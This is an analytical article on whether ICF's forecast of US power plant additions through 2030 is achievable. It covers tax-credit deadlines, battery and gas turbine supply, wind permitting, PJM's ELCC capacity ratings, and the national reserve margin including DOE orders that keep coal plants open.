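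Developers also missed their plan in 2025. Halfway through that year they had finished 22.3 GW and expected to reach 64 GW by December, according to Inside Climate News' *Solar and Batteries Lead US Power Plant Additions by a Lot*. They reached 53 GW, 17% less than planned, because about a quarter of the capacity planned for the second half was delayed or canceled. If they fall short of the 2026 plan by the same 17%, they will add 71 GW that year.

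The seasonal pattern gives a second estimate. About 42% of 2025's new capacity opened in the first half of the year, and the same pattern in 2026 would produce 68 GW, exactly ICF's figure. But two unusual projects inflated the first half of 2026. SunZia, a pair of New Mexico wind farms totaling 3.65 GW, had been in development for about a decade, and Vineyard Wind also took years. Scaling up only the other projects and then adding these two gives 62 GW. ICF's 68 GW is within the range of these estimates, but reaching it would require a strong finish to the year.

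Not counting SunZia and Vineyard Wind, developers opened only about 8% more capacity in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. New solar capacity fell from about 12 GW to 11.5 GW, while new battery capacity rose from 5.9 GW to 8.2 GW.

Battery figures are available for three more months. Operators had added 12.4 GW in 2026 by the end of September and planned to add 6.0 GW in December alone, according to Joule Post's *US Battery Storage Capacity Reaches 55.7 GW After 18.2 GW Added* (2026). They added about 6 GW in the whole last quarter of 2025. If they add that much again in the last quarter of 2026, the year's total will be a record of more than 18 GW, still well below the 24.3 GW in the February plan.

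### What 100 GW a year would take

How hard it will be to build the capacity forecast for the later years depends on which technologies have to provide it. ICF's public figures give five-year totals for each technology but no yearly split, so the next table uses an assumed split for 2026 and 2027. It starts from the 2026 pace, allows some growth in solar and gas, and generously includes every battery planned for 2027. The total is about 140 GW, close to ICF's 144 GW for the two years.

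| | ICF, 2026–2030 | Assumed for 2026 and 2027 together | Needed each year, 2028–2030 | Recent level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar | 177 GW | 60 GW | 39 GW | 30.8 GW in 2024, the record |
| Batteries | 120 GW | 45 GW | 25 GW | 18.2 GW in the year to September 2026 |
| Gas | 77 GW | 13 GW | 21 GW | 6.3 GW planned for 2026 |
| Onshore wind | 62 GW | 18 GW | 15 GW | 5.5 GW in the first half of 2026 |

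Developers would have to build solar and batteries about 30% to 40% faster than they ever have, which is a large but believable increase given how fast both industries have grown. Gas construction would have to more than triple. Onshore wind looks closer to its target than it is, because a single project, SunZia, supplied two-thirds of the capacity added in the first half of 2026.

### Solar and the tax deadlines

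In July 2025, Congress passed a tax law that ends the federal tax credit for solar and wind earlier than previously scheduled. A project's deadline to qualify now depends on when its construction began.

| Construction began | Deadline to open and keep the credit | Limit on foreign content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 2025 | End of 2029 | No |
| 1 January to 4 July 2026 | End of 2030 | Yes |
| After 4 July 2026 | End of 2027 | Yes |

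The first two deadlines come from a Treasury rule that gives developers four calendar years to finish after the year they start. A developer who misses a deadline can still try to prove that work never stopped. The foreign-content limit restricts how much of a project's equipment may come from companies with ties to China and a few other countries. For solar and wind projects begun in 2026, at least 40% of the equipment by cost must come from other suppliers, and that share rises for projects begun later.

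These dates make the unusual late rise to 100 GW a year in ICF's forecast easier to believe. Developers had a strong reason to start as many projects as they could before July 2026, and they now have an equally strong reason to finish them by 2029 or 2030. If a project counting on the 30% investment credit misses the deadline, its owner's net capital cost rises by about 43%, from 70 cents to a dollar for each dollar spent.

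Starting a project commits a developer to much less than finishing it. Since August 2025 the Treasury has required most developers to do physical work to show that a project has started, whereas it used to accept spending 5% of the project's cost. But work on a custom-built transformer, or on a road inside the site for maintenance vehicles, can qualify, and either costs little compared with a whole solar farm. Some developers will have started more projects than they can connect or finance, just as they once took more places in the queue than they could use.

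Projects begun since 4 July 2026 have little more than a year left to open if they are to get a tax credit. Small projects have the best chance of opening in time. The 207 solar plants that opened in the first half of 2026 averaged 55 MW, and Illinois had the most, with 36. Eric Gimon of the think tank Energy Innovation told Inside Climate News that such projects are "just easier to build" and have far more possible sites. At the same average size, adding 39 GW a year would take about 700 solar plants, compared with 207 in six months, and each would need a site, a local permit and a grid connection.

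Solar additions fell from 30.8 GW in 2024 to 27.2 GW in 2025, after the rules became uncertain, and did not recover in the first half of 2026. If ICF's 177 GW forecast is right, the rush of projects begun before the July deadline should appear in EIA's data on completed plants during 2027.

### Battery supply and tariffs

Batteries kept their tax credit, and projects that start construction as late as 2033 can claim it in full. Developers therefore have no reason to rush, and there is no reason to expect a sudden drop in 2030. Batteries face a stricter limit on foreign content than solar, however. For battery projects begun in 2026, at least 55% of the equipment by cost must come from suppliers outside the restricted group, and that share rises to 75% for projects begun after 2029.

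That limit is a real constraint because Chinese companies make most of the world's cells for grid batteries. The main US tariff on Chinese grid batteries also rose from 7.5% to 25% at the start of 2026. Developers can buy from Korean-owned and other factories in the United States, pay more for Chinese cells and give up the credit, or wait. The third-quarter figures show no sign that many are waiting. In the first nine months of 2026, companies installed batteries with 48.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage capacity, 20% more than a year earlier, according to Joule Post's *US Battery Storage Passes 200 GWh as Third-Quarter Installations Hit 14.3 GWh* (2026).

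Geography may limit battery growth sooner than the supply of batteries does. Texas and California hold 64% of the country's grid batteries, and Texas alone accounts for 10.0 GW of the 24.3 GW that owners plan to add from October 2026 through September 2027. Batteries there earn money by charging when solar power is cheap and selling in the evening, and each new battery narrows that price difference for the others. To keep adding 25 GW a year, developers will probably need to build more in states where few have built so far.

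EIA's forecasters seem to accept the owners' plans for next year. In November they expected the power sector to add more than 26 GW of batteries in 2027 (Walton, 2026, *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met*). Given how much of the 2025 and 2026 plans slipped, 20 GW may be a safer guess.

### Gas turbines

New gas plants depend on large turbines, and three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, build most of the world's supply. Buyers now wait years for delivery. The manufacturers saw orders collapse after the 2002 boom and have been cautious about adding factories. Data centers that install their own generators compete for some of the same equipment.

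Prices have also risen. David Villagrana, a lawyer for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), said that turbine costs and shortages are "already making new gas plants more expensive and slower to build". The quote appears in *Fossil fuel generation pipeline rebounds while new clean generation slows* (DiGangi, 2026), an article on EDF's study of planned plants. EDF campaigns for clean energy, so it has a reason to stress these problems, but recent completions also suggest that construction is slow. Only three combined-cycle plants opened in the first half of 2026, the largest of them the 900 MW Trumbull Energy Center in Ohio.

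Two facts support ICF's forecast. EIA's list of planned plants includes many gas projects for the last years of the decade, when ICF's forecast requires them. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from Interconnection.fyi, a firm that tracks interconnection queues, also reports that gas projects in the queues complete "at much higher rates" than solar, storage and wind. That record comes mostly from years when developers could get turbines on time, so it may overstate gas projects' chances now.

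A gas plant due in 2030 should already have a turbine on order, because construction takes about three years and crews need the turbine well before they finish. Counting turbine orders matched to named US power plants would therefore test ICF's 77 GW figure better than any list of announcements.

A delay in gas would also do more damage than the same delay in solar, because planners count on most of a gas plant's capacity at peak. If all the gas plants due in 2030 slipped by one year, installed capacity that year would be about 21 GW lower. On the invented grid, planners counted on 10 GW at peak for every 12 GW of gas installed. At that rate, the delay would remove about 18 GW at peak, nearly all of the 20 GW of excess capacity that ICF expects for 2030.

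### Wind permits

Onshore wind is the weakest part of the forecast. Nine projects totaling 5.5 GW opened in the first half of 2026, but one of them, SunZia, accounted for 3.65 GW. None of the nine was in Texas, which has more wind power than any other state. The other eight projects added 1.8 GW, and five years at that pace would add about 18 GW. Including SunZia, the total would be about 22 GW, while ICF forecasts 62 GW.

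Wind developers face the same tax deadlines as solar developers, plus a federal obstacle that most solar farms on private land avoid. Modern turbines are far taller than 200 feet, the height above which a builder must notify the Federal Aviation Administration and wait for its finding on air safety. The federal government can therefore delay a wind farm on private land without refusing it a permit. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop issuing new approvals for wind projects. A federal judge struck down the halt in December 2025, but developers with fixed tax deadlines can't recover the lost year.

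On 19 November 2026, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permitting, and the solar and storage industry is pressing the House to follow. Even if the bill becomes law soon, it would come late for wind farms that must open by 2030. Some projects that began construction before July 2026 will still open in a rush near the deadline, so 22 GW is probably too low. But to reach ICF's figure, the wind industry would have to build about 15 GW a year, and apart from SunZia it is building at a quarter of that rate.

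### Other forecasts on the same terms

Forecasts of new capacity often disagree because they count different things. Some include rooftop solar, some leave out gas, and some measure batteries in gigawatt-hours. Others report what developers plan to build without estimating how much of it will be completed.

In a 2025 report, ICF said the grid needed about 80 GW of new capacity a year over the next 20 years, roughly double the pace at the time, according to Utility Dive. Its 2026 forecast averages 89 GW a year. The increase does not mean that ICF has become more optimistic, because the earlier figure is what ICF thought the country needed, while the later one is what it expects developers to build in five years.

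The SUN DAY Campaign, a group that promotes renewable energy, gives a higher figure. Using EIA data through May 2026, it calculated that renewables and batteries would add 83 GW over the following 12 months, according to North American Clean Energy (2026). That total includes small-scale solar but not gas. If developers complete the same share of their plans as in 2025, the total would be about 69 GW. ICF's additions for 2026 and 2027 average 72 GW a year, or about 65 GW without gas. Rooftop panels could account for the remaining difference of about 4 GW.

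The main rival forecast for batteries is higher than ICF's. The Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA), a trade group, and the research firm Benchmark Mineral Intelligence expect the United States to have 708 GWh of storage by 2030. The country had about 150 GWh at the start of 2026, so their forecast implies roughly 555 GWh of additions over the five years ICF's forecast covers. Batteries added in 2026 hold about four hours of energy at full power. If later ones do too, those additions equal about 140 GW, compared with ICF's 120 GW. SEIA also counts batteries in homes and businesses, which may account for much of the extra 20 GW.

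EDF's study is harder to compare with a yearly forecast because it tracks the pipeline, the projects that developers have proposed but not finished. It found that the fossil fuel pipeline had recovered while new clean generation was slowing. Solar and batteries can still make up most of the plants that open, because a gas plant proposed in 2026 would open around 2030 or later and the solar farms opening now entered the pipeline years ago. A slowing clean pipeline matters most to ICF's forecast in 2029 and 2030, when developers will have finished many of the projects they started before the tax deadline and their replacements will have to compete without a tax credit.

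## Converting installed capacity into capacity at peak

Even if developers build everything in ICF's forecast on time, planners will count on only about 191 GW of the 445 GW, or 43%, when the grid is most at risk. ICF's web page for the report doesn't list the ratings behind that figure, but grid operators publish their own ratings and methods, so readers can redo the conversion and check whether 191 GW is reasonable.

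### How planners calculate ELCC

A resource's effective load carrying capability (ELCC) is the extra demand it lets the grid serve at the same reliability. Planners calculate it in four steps:

1. Simulate the grid hour by hour through many possible years, combining past weather with random plant failures.
2. Find the expected shortfall, meaning the energy that customers wanted and the grid could not supply.
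3. Add the resource and run the simulation again, which gives a smaller shortfall.
4. Raise demand by the same amount in every hour until the shortfall returns to its old level.

In symbols, let S(D, G) be the expected shortfall with demand D and existing plants G. For a resource with installed capacity C, planners look for the extra demand E that satisfies

S(D + E, G + C) = S(D, G)

and the ELCC rating is E ÷ C.

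Suppose planners simulate ten years on the invented grid and find shortages in only two hours. The grid is 300 MW short on a July evening and 500 MW short on a January morning, so the total shortfall is 800 MWh. Every other hour has at least 400 MW to spare. The planners then test 100 MW of each resource, with outputs also invented for this example.

| 100 MW of | Output, July evening | Output, January morning | Shortfall left | Extra demand that restores 800 MWh | Rating |
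| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar | 30 MW | 0 MW | 770 MWh | 15 MW | 15% |
| Batteries | 100 MW | 20 MW | 680 MWh | 60 MW | 60% |
| Gas | 90 MW | 60 MW | 650 MWh | 75 MW | 75% |

Each extra megawatt of demand adds 2 MWh to the shortfall, 1 MWh in each of the two hours. Solar removes 30 MWh, so 15 MW of extra demand returns the shortfall to its original level. However much energy the panels produce in other hours, it doesn't affect the rating.

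Capacity factors, which Windtech International cited, therefore can't explain ICF's reduction. A battery that can run at full power for four hours has a capacity factor of at most 17% if it empties once a day, but PJM rates it at 59%. For solar, ICF's output figures give a capacity factor of 11% to 34%, while PJM's rating is at most 10%. Combined-cycle gas has similar values on both measures, which may be why the two seemed interchangeable.

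### PJM's version of the calculation

PJM's model starts with 31 years of weather, from June 1993 to May 2024 (PJM, October 2025). PJM shifts each year's weather by up to six days in either direction, because a cold spell that fell on a weekend could have fallen on a weekday. This gives 13 versions of each year, or 403 demand scenarios. PJM combines each scenario with 100 random draws of how plants have performed since 2012 on days with similar temperatures, for a total of 40,300 simulated years.

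In any hour when power plants can't meet demand, the model uses demand response first and then batteries, which recharge when there is surplus power. PJM adjusts demand in the model until shortages occur on average one day in ten years, the usual US reliability standard.

PJM then takes a shortcut. Instead of raising demand after adding each resource, it compares 100 MW of the resource with 100 MW of perfect capacity, an imaginary plant that never fails:

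rating = reduction in shortfall from the resource ÷ reduction in shortfall from perfect capacity

On the invented grid, 100 MW of perfect capacity would remove 200 MWh and solar removes 30 MWh, so the shortcut also gives 15%. The next table has PJM's results for June 2027 through May 2028.

| 100 MW added | Expected shortfall per year | Reduction | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1,809.3 MWh | – | – |
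| Perfect capacity | 1,768.7 MWh | 40.6 MWh | 100% |
| Nuclear | 1,770.7 MWh | 38.6 MWh | 95% |
| Combined-cycle gas | 1,779.2 MWh | 30.1 MWh | 74% |
| Four-hour batteries | 1,785.6 MWh | 23.7 MWh | 58% |
| Onshore wind | 1,792.8 MWh | 16.5 MWh | 41% |
| Solar that tracks the sun | 1,806.0 MWh | 3.3 MWh | 8% |

In the average simulated year, 100 MW of perfect capacity reduces unserved energy by 40.6 MWh. Running during the year's 0.352 hours of shortage accounts for about 35 MWh of that, and the rest comes from power supplied at other times. During a cold spell lasting several days, for example, extra power at 3 a.m. can recharge batteries that would otherwise start the next day empty.

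For 2027–28, PJM needs accredited capacity equal to only 92.6% of its forecast peak, or 152 GW for a peak of 164 GW. In a shortage hour, the plants' total output equals demand minus the shortfall. PJM's simulated shortages fall mostly in winter, when demand can be lower than at the summer peak, so the accredited total can be lower too. Measured in installed capacity, the same requirement is a 20% reserve. The 15% reserve over accredited capacity on the invented grid therefore doesn't apply to PJM, and ICF's 191 GW is comparable only with a requirement that counts capacity the same way.

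### Reconstructing the 191 GW

The table below applies PJM's ratings to the four technologies in ICF's forecast, and is not ICF's own calculation. The 2028–29 ratings come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction*. The 2030–31 ratings, which cover the first full winter after ICF's forecast ends, come from PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29*. The table assumes that all solar is tracking, all batteries are four-hour systems and all gas plants are combined-cycle.

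| | Installed | Rating, 2028–29 | At peak | Rating, 2030–31 | At peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar | 177 GW | 10% | 17.7 GW | 8% | 14.2 GW |
| Batteries | 120 GW | 59% | 70.8 GW | 42% | 50.4 GW |
| Gas | 77 GW | 78% | 60.1 GW | 73% | 56.2 GW |
| Onshore wind | 62 GW | 34% | 21.1 GW | 40% | 24.8 GW |
| Total | 436 GW | 39% | 170 GW | 33% | 146 GW |

Both totals are below ICF's 191 GW. The remaining 9 GW of ICF's forecast, whose technology is unknown, could add 8 or 9 GW if it were nuclear and much less if it were something else. The totals would still fall short by at least 12 GW on the 2028–29 ratings and 36 GW on the later ones. If half of the gas plants were combustion turbines, a simpler type that runs mainly at peaks, the 2028–29 total would fall by 4 GW.

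Most of the gap probably comes from applying PJM's ratings to the whole country. PJM gives solar little credit because its shortages occur in winter. If ICF used PJM's 2028–29 ratings for everything else, a national solar rating of 17% to 22% would bring the total to 191 GW. That solar rating is plausible because many US grids run short on summer evenings. A battery rating of about 70% to 77% would also close the gap. Readers can't tell from ICF's total alone which of these it assumed.

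The battery rating is the most important uncertainty. Batteries supply 71 GW of the 170 GW, more than any other technology, and their rating changes fastest. The drop from 59% to 42% removes 20 GW, which is equal to more than three-quarters of the 26 GW of excess capacity that ICF finds in the country today. If ICF used today's battery ratings for plants that open in 2030, its 191 GW is too high for any grid that resembles PJM. ICF may have allowed for some of this decline, because its 2025 report adjusted operators' ratings for expected changes.

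### When shortages happen

For most of the industry's history, planners could judge the risk of a shortage by looking at the hour of highest demand, usually a summer afternoon. Solar has made shortages in that hour much less likely. ERCOT (2025) now also publishes reserve margins for the hour of highest net demand, which is demand minus wind and solar output, and considers that hour a better guide to risk. The hour of highest net demand typically comes in the early evening in summer and before the sun is well up in winter.

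In PJM, the risk of a power shortage has shifted from summer to winter. The first two rows below are PJM's results for 2027–28, which count November through April as winter. The last two are calculated from PJM's published totals.

| | Summer | Winter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of days with a shortage | 24% | 76% |
| Share of the expected shortfall | 5% | 95% |
| Hours of shortage on such a day | 1.9 | 4.0 |
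| Average size of the shortage | 1.8 GW | 5.6 GW |

Winter shortages are about twice as long as summer ones and three times as deep. A solar farm can help on a July evening and still receive a rating below 10%, because almost all the shortfall occurs in winter, often when it is dark.

Wind farms produce more in winter, but in PJM's auction their accredited capacity can't exceed what PJM has found the grid can carry from them in summer. PJM's *Accreditation Methodology* (2025) gives the example of a 100 MW wind farm with a 40% rating and rights to deliver only 20 MW in summer, which counts for 20 MW. The owner can offer the rest as winter-only capacity, but it counts only if PJM can match it with an equal summer-only offer. In the auction for 2025–26, about 1 GW of accredited winter capacity found no match. The reconstruction's 21 GW for wind could therefore be too high under PJM's current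 rules.

### Battery duration

A battery's rating depends on whether it can last through a shortage. For 2028–29, PJM rates four-hour batteries at 59%, six-hour at 68%, eight-hour at 71% and ten-hour at 78%. PJM expects the ratings to fall steeply after that, to 19% for four-hour batteries and 47% for ten-hour batteries by 2042–43.

PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) attributes the decline mainly to rising winter risk. Demand stays high for many hours in cold weather, and plants that fail tend to stay out of service. When a shortage continues overnight, batteries start the next morning empty, and adding more doesn't help because they have nothing to charge from. These later ratings are only indicative because they depend on a vendor's forecast of which plants will open and close.

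A rule change for one resource can also change the rating of another. Until recently, PJM's model counted demand response only during certain hours. After PJM began counting it around the clock, the rating for demand response rose from 69% for 2026–27 to 92% for 2027–28. The rating for four-hour batteries also rose, from 50% to 58%, although the batteries had not improved. The model uses demand response before batteries, so the batteries now keep more charge for the worst hours.

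ICF forecasts 120 GW of batteries but doesn't say how long they can run at full power. If they were all eight-hour batteries, they would count as 85 GW under PJM's 2028–29 ratings, about 14 GW more than if they were all four-hour batteries. But most new batteries can run at full power for only about four hours, and longer-duration ones cost more per gigawatt.

### Adding more of the same resource

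As planners add more of one technology, the shortages that remain are the ones it does little to prevent. Suppose they add solar to the invented grid one gigawatt at a time, and each gigawatt produces 300 MW on the July evening. The first two gigawatts each let the grid serve another 150 MW of demand. By then the July shortage is gone and all 800 MWh of shortfall is on the January morning, before the panels produce anything, so a third gigawatt doesn't let the grid serve any more demand.

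The same thing happens to wind in PJM's forecasts, though more gradually. Its rating climbs to 41% in 2031–32 and then drops to 18% by 2042–43. During a severe cold spell in 2014, wind farms performed well on 7 January and less well on 8 January. The rating drops because, as developers build more wind, simulated shortages stop occurring on days like 7 January and more of them occur on days like 8 January.

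In its 2025 study, PJM projected that installed capacity would grow by 40 GW between 2027–28 and 2035–36, after subtracting plants that close, but that accredited capacity would grow by only 6 GW. The average rating would fall from 77% to 67%, because the plants that close have higher ratings than their replacements and because some ratings fall over time. ICF's 445 GW is harder to interpret because it does not subtract closures.

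The ratings in the reconstruction also apply to the next 100 MW of each technology. Using them for 120 GW of batteries assumes that the resource mix elsewhere is similar to the one behind PJM's ratings. Texas and California already have most of the country's grid batteries, so new batteries there may add less capacity at peak than the same batteries would in a state with few, and a national average doesn't show that difference.

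### Gas plants in cold weather

Gas plants can run at any hour, but they often fail together. In severe cold, wells and pipelines freeze, equipment at the plants breaks and homes compete for the same fuel. RTO Insider's *PJM Gas Generator Failures Eyed in Elliott Storm Review* reported that more than a third of PJM's gas units were unavailable on 24 December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, although PJM avoided blackouts.

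Capstone's *One Simple Trick to Lower Electricity Prices in PJM* puts the penalties for plants that failed in the storm at $1.25 billion. About a year later, FERC approved new PJM rules that lowered the accredited capacity of gas plants. Planners had previously treated most breakdowns as independent of one another, so they considered it very unlikely that a third of the fleet would fail at once. The new method is based on how whole groups of plants performed on actual cold days.

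In the 2028–29 ratings, combustion turbines that burn only gas are credited with 67% of their installed capacity, while those that can switch to oil stored on site are credited with 79%. If that 12-point difference applied to all 77 GW of gas in ICF's forecast, it would add about 9 GW of capacity at peak.

An average rating can still be too optimistic for a particular storm. In March testimony, Goggin (2026) cited figures from SPP, the grid operator for much of the central plains. Gas plants there delivered 43% of their accredited capacity during the blackouts of Winter Storm Uri in 2021, compared with 82% in two later storms. Wind delivered between 100% and 350% of its accredited capacity in the three storms, partly because SPP had credited it with so little. A grid with many gas plants can therefore have enough accredited capacity and still run short in an unusually bad storm.

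### SemiAnalysis's challenge to PJM's model

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centers, argues that PJM's ratings are now too low. It spent six months rebuilding PJM's model and concluded that PJM undercounts the capacity of its existing plants by 3.8 GW (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*). The firm gives two reasons: PJM's model leaves out the extra power that turbines produce in cold, dense air, and it still gives old failures full weight even though owners have prepared their plants for winter since Winter Storm Elliott.

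PJM's July auction fell 6.8 GW short of its requirement (PJM, 2026), and the 3.8 GW would cover 56% of that gap. Boswall and colleagues estimate that better modeling would have saved customers $6.7 billion for 2025–26 and $4.9 billion for 2026–27, a total they round to $12 billion. For comparison, Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that charges from PJM's last four auctions totaled $63.6 billion.

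The savings for 2025–26 are possible with PJM buying only 14 MW less capacity because it pays nearly every plant it buys from the same price. PJM bought 138 GW of capacity in July, so a price cut of $133 per megawatt per day saves $6.7 billion a year. When supply is tight, a small change in accredited capacity can move the price that much.

PJM had already accepted part of the criticism. In June 2025 it wrote that its limits on plant output "may underrepresent some resources' full winter capability" and proposed changing them. Its example is a gas or other thermal plant that can deliver 180 MW in summer and 200 MW in winter. The model caps the plant at 180 MW all year and counts 75% of that, or 135 MW. With a winter limit of 200 MW, the plant would count for 80% of its summer capacity, or 144 MW.

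PJM also proposed giving recent performance more weight and correcting a mismatch in the model's weather data. When PJM shifts a year's weather by a few days, it shifts demand too but leaves plant performance on the original dates. The model may then combine demand from a very cold day with plant failures typical of a milder one, which makes the grid look safer than it is. In July 2025, PJM estimated how the changes would affect its accredited capacity relative to its requirement.

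| Proposed change | Effect on PJM's margin |
| --- | --- |
| Matching plant performance to the shifted weather | −4,000 MW |
| Winter output limits for thermal plants | +1,800 MW |
| Both changes together | −1,200 MW |
| Both changes, plus more weight on recent performance | −1,200 MW |

PJM agrees that its model undercounts winter output, but it expected the full set of corrections to tighten supply. That estimate leaves out a related change that would let wind farms sell more of their winter output, which PJM expected to add significant supply. The estimate is still a serious problem for SemiAnalysis's 3.8 GW figure. If SemiAnalysis's rebuild fixes the errors that make supply look too low but keeps the weather mismatch, which makes supply look too high, then 3.8 GW overstates the gain.

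The effect of winter preparation is harder to judge because PJM's data for the coldest weather cover only seven days of plant performance since 2012. SemiAnalysis complains that a few failures on those days can lower gas ratings for years, but a few uneventful winters are weak evidence that the problem is solved. PJM argued that ratings should improve only after plants have performed well in real cold, and it expected giving recent years extra weight to make almost no difference at first.

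On 20 August 2025, none of the proposed packages won the required two-thirds majority of PJM's members. PJM then hired the consulting firm E3 to review the model. *PJM ELCC / RRS Model Evaluation* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2025) called the model "fit for purpose" and consistent with industry practice, but listed the summer cap, the equal weight on old outages and the weather mismatch among its weaknesses. PJM's *Effective Load Carrying Capability Senior Task Force Monthly Progress Report* (February 2026) still gave no completion date for the work.

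Boswall and colleagues call PJM's model a "black box", while Ming and colleagues consider its transparency a standard for other markets. Both firms have a financial interest, since PJM paid for E3's review and SemiAnalysis sells access to its rebuilt model. PJM's own admission is better evidence that the winter cap is a flaw. The $12 billion figure is much less certain, because it depends on the 3.8 GW figure and on how the auctions would have cleared with different ratings. The money also went to plant owners, so it was "wasted" only if the higher payments did nothing to keep plants open or get new ones built.

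The dispute has little effect on ICF's 191 GW. In PJM's example, a winter limit raises a plant's accredited capacity by about 7%. The same increase for the 60 GW of new gas capacity in the reconstruction would add 4 GW, or 2% of ICF's total. A ten-point change in the battery rating would change the total by three times as much.

The effect on existing plants could be larger. SemiAnalysis's 3.8 GW is about 2.5% of PJM's accredited capacity, and ICF's current national surplus is about 3% of total capacity. Correcting a 2.5% error in every region's ratings would nearly double that surplus if the ratings were too low, or remove most of it if they were too high. But winter limits would matter little for grids whose worst hours come in summer, so PJM's error probably doesn't apply nationwide.

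## Adding up the national margin

ICF expects 191 GW of new capacity at peak by 2030, yet a smaller cushion than today's, 20 GW instead of 26 GW. A simple balance shows whether those figures fit together:

excess = existing accredited capacity + additions − retirements − lower ratings − peak demand × (1 + required reserve)

ICF puts the 26 GW at roughly 3% of total capacity, which implies a total of about 870 GW. US installed capacity is well over 1,200 GW, so the 870 GW must be accredited capacity.

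The best public starting point for peak demand is the record for the lower 48 states, 759 GW on 29 July 2025, from EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* (2025). *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* (Storrow, 2026) reported that demand came close to record levels again in early July 2026, so the table uses 760 GW for 2026, along with ICF's 14% growth and a 15% reserve.

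| | GW |
| --- | --- |
| Excess capacity in 2026 | 26 |
| New capacity at peak | +191 |
| Growth in peak demand, 14% of 760 GW | −106 |
| Reserve on that growth, 15% | −16 |
| Left before retirements and lower ratings | 95 |
| ICF's excess capacity in 2030 | 20 |
| Difference still to explain | 75 |

ICF's figures fit together only if retirements, lower ratings and differences in counting take away about 75 GW.

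### What could account for 75 GW

Retirements probably explain the largest part of the difference. S&P Global (2026) counted over 4 GW of coal plants and 6 GW of gas plants due to close in 2026. Four more years at that pace would remove about 40 GW of installed capacity, or 32 GW if planners credit the plants at 80%. The US Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025) assumed that 104 GW of coal, gas and other firm plants would close by 2030. At the same 80% credit, that is 83 GW, more than the whole difference.

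Timing could explain nearly as much as retirements at S&P Global's pace. ICF says the country has the 26 GW now, but its 191 GW includes plants that open during 2026. If the 26 GW already includes all of that year's plants, about 30 GW is counted twice, and only 45 GW is left to explain. Plants that open in the autumn of 2030 also can't supply power that summer, so if ICF's 20 GW refers to the summer of 2030, up to 25 GW more shouldn't count.

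Each 1% cut in the average rating of existing plants would remove about 9 GW. PJM expects its rating for combined-cycle gas to fall from 78% to 73% between 2028–29 and 2030–31, which would cut the capacity credited to each plant by about 6%. Such a cut is less likely on grids that run short in summer. Existing batteries matter less than gas because there were about 43 GW of them at the start of 2026, so even a drop in their rating from 59% to 42% would remove only 7 GW.

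The difference also depends on the base. Wilson and colleagues' national peak of 829 GW is the sum of regional peaks that fall on different days. With that figure as the base, growth and its reserve take 133 GW, and the difference shrinks to 64 GW. ICF's "roughly 3%" is too rounded to show which base it used. A lower reserve would instead widen the difference, to 91 GW with no reserve on the new demand.

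So ICF's total is plausible. Retirements at the 2026 pace, one year of double counting and a 1.5% cut in ratings would add up to 75 GW. But ICF's total is hard to reconcile with 104 GW of closures, so ICF probably expects many fewer plants to close than DOE did.

### Old plants kept open by federal order

DOE's own orders are one reason to expect fewer closures. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets DOE order plants to run in an emergency, and in May 2025 it began using that power to stop old plants from retiring. By April 2026 its orders covered six plants with about 4.4 GW of capacity, according to POWER Magazine (2026). DOE added a seventh, the Stanton coal plant in Florida, in June. All of them burn coal except Eddystone in Pennsylvania, which burns oil and gas.

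DOE's (2026) log also includes many orders that last only a few days. Grid operators and utilities request these when supply is tight so that they can run plants beyond pollution limits or call on backup generators. These orders help while they last but don't change the long-term balance of supply and demand.

At an 80% rating, the six plants would count for about 3.5 GW, a sixth of ICF's 2030 cushion, but they actually contribute less. In *Trump's DOE keeps forcing coal plants to stay open. Here's the latest*, Kempe describes the Schahfer plant in Indiana as already half-broken when DOE ordered it to stay open, and it went offline for repairs in February 2026. The Centralia plant in Washington State sat idle for months. DOE renewed its order for the Culley plant in Indiana even though the owner had asked it not to.

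More DOE orders blocking plant closures could change the sum considerably. More than 20 coal units are due to close before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. If DOE blocked every closure at the 2026 pace, the country would keep about 32 GW that the balance above subtracts, and the 2030 cushion would rise from 20 GW to about 52 GW. ICF's analysts listed delayed retirements among the measures that may help some regions while new plants are being built.

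Customers are likely to pay for this. The Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that opposes coal, estimates the extra cost to ratepayers plant by plant, using the owners' reimbursement requests where they have filed them. Its total had reached about $430 million by 6 August. Utility Dive reported that a study for Earthjustice, another environmental group, found it could cost more than $3 billion if DOE kept open every large fossil plant due to close by the end of 2028.

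The orders are also legally vulnerable. On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted 3–0 to strike down one of the orders for the Campbell coal plant in Michigan (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The judges wrote that DOE's reading of "emergency" "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). Two months later DOE issued a seventh order for the plant, whose owner has spent more than $300 million keeping it open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

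That order runs until 12 February 2027. Erin Melly of the research firm Capstone told Utility Dive that 90-day orders don't necessarily fit grid operators' years-ahead planning. A grid operator deciding whether it can serve a new data center in 2029 can't safely count a plant whose permission to stay open ends in February 2027.

### How quickly 20 GW could disappear

The next table shows the balance for each year. It starts from 26 GW in 2026, which already includes that year's plants, and counts 43% of the capacity added later as available at peak. It subtracts 11 GW a year for retirements and lower ratings, the amount that brings ICF's case to 20 GW in 2030.

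| Excess capacity, GW | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICF's demand and construction | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Peak demand grows one point a year faster | 10 | 2 | −8 | −19 |
| Peak demand grows one point a year slower | 27 | 38 | 48 | 58 |
| Every plant opens six months late | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 17% of the new capacity never opens | 13 | 7 | 0 | −7 |

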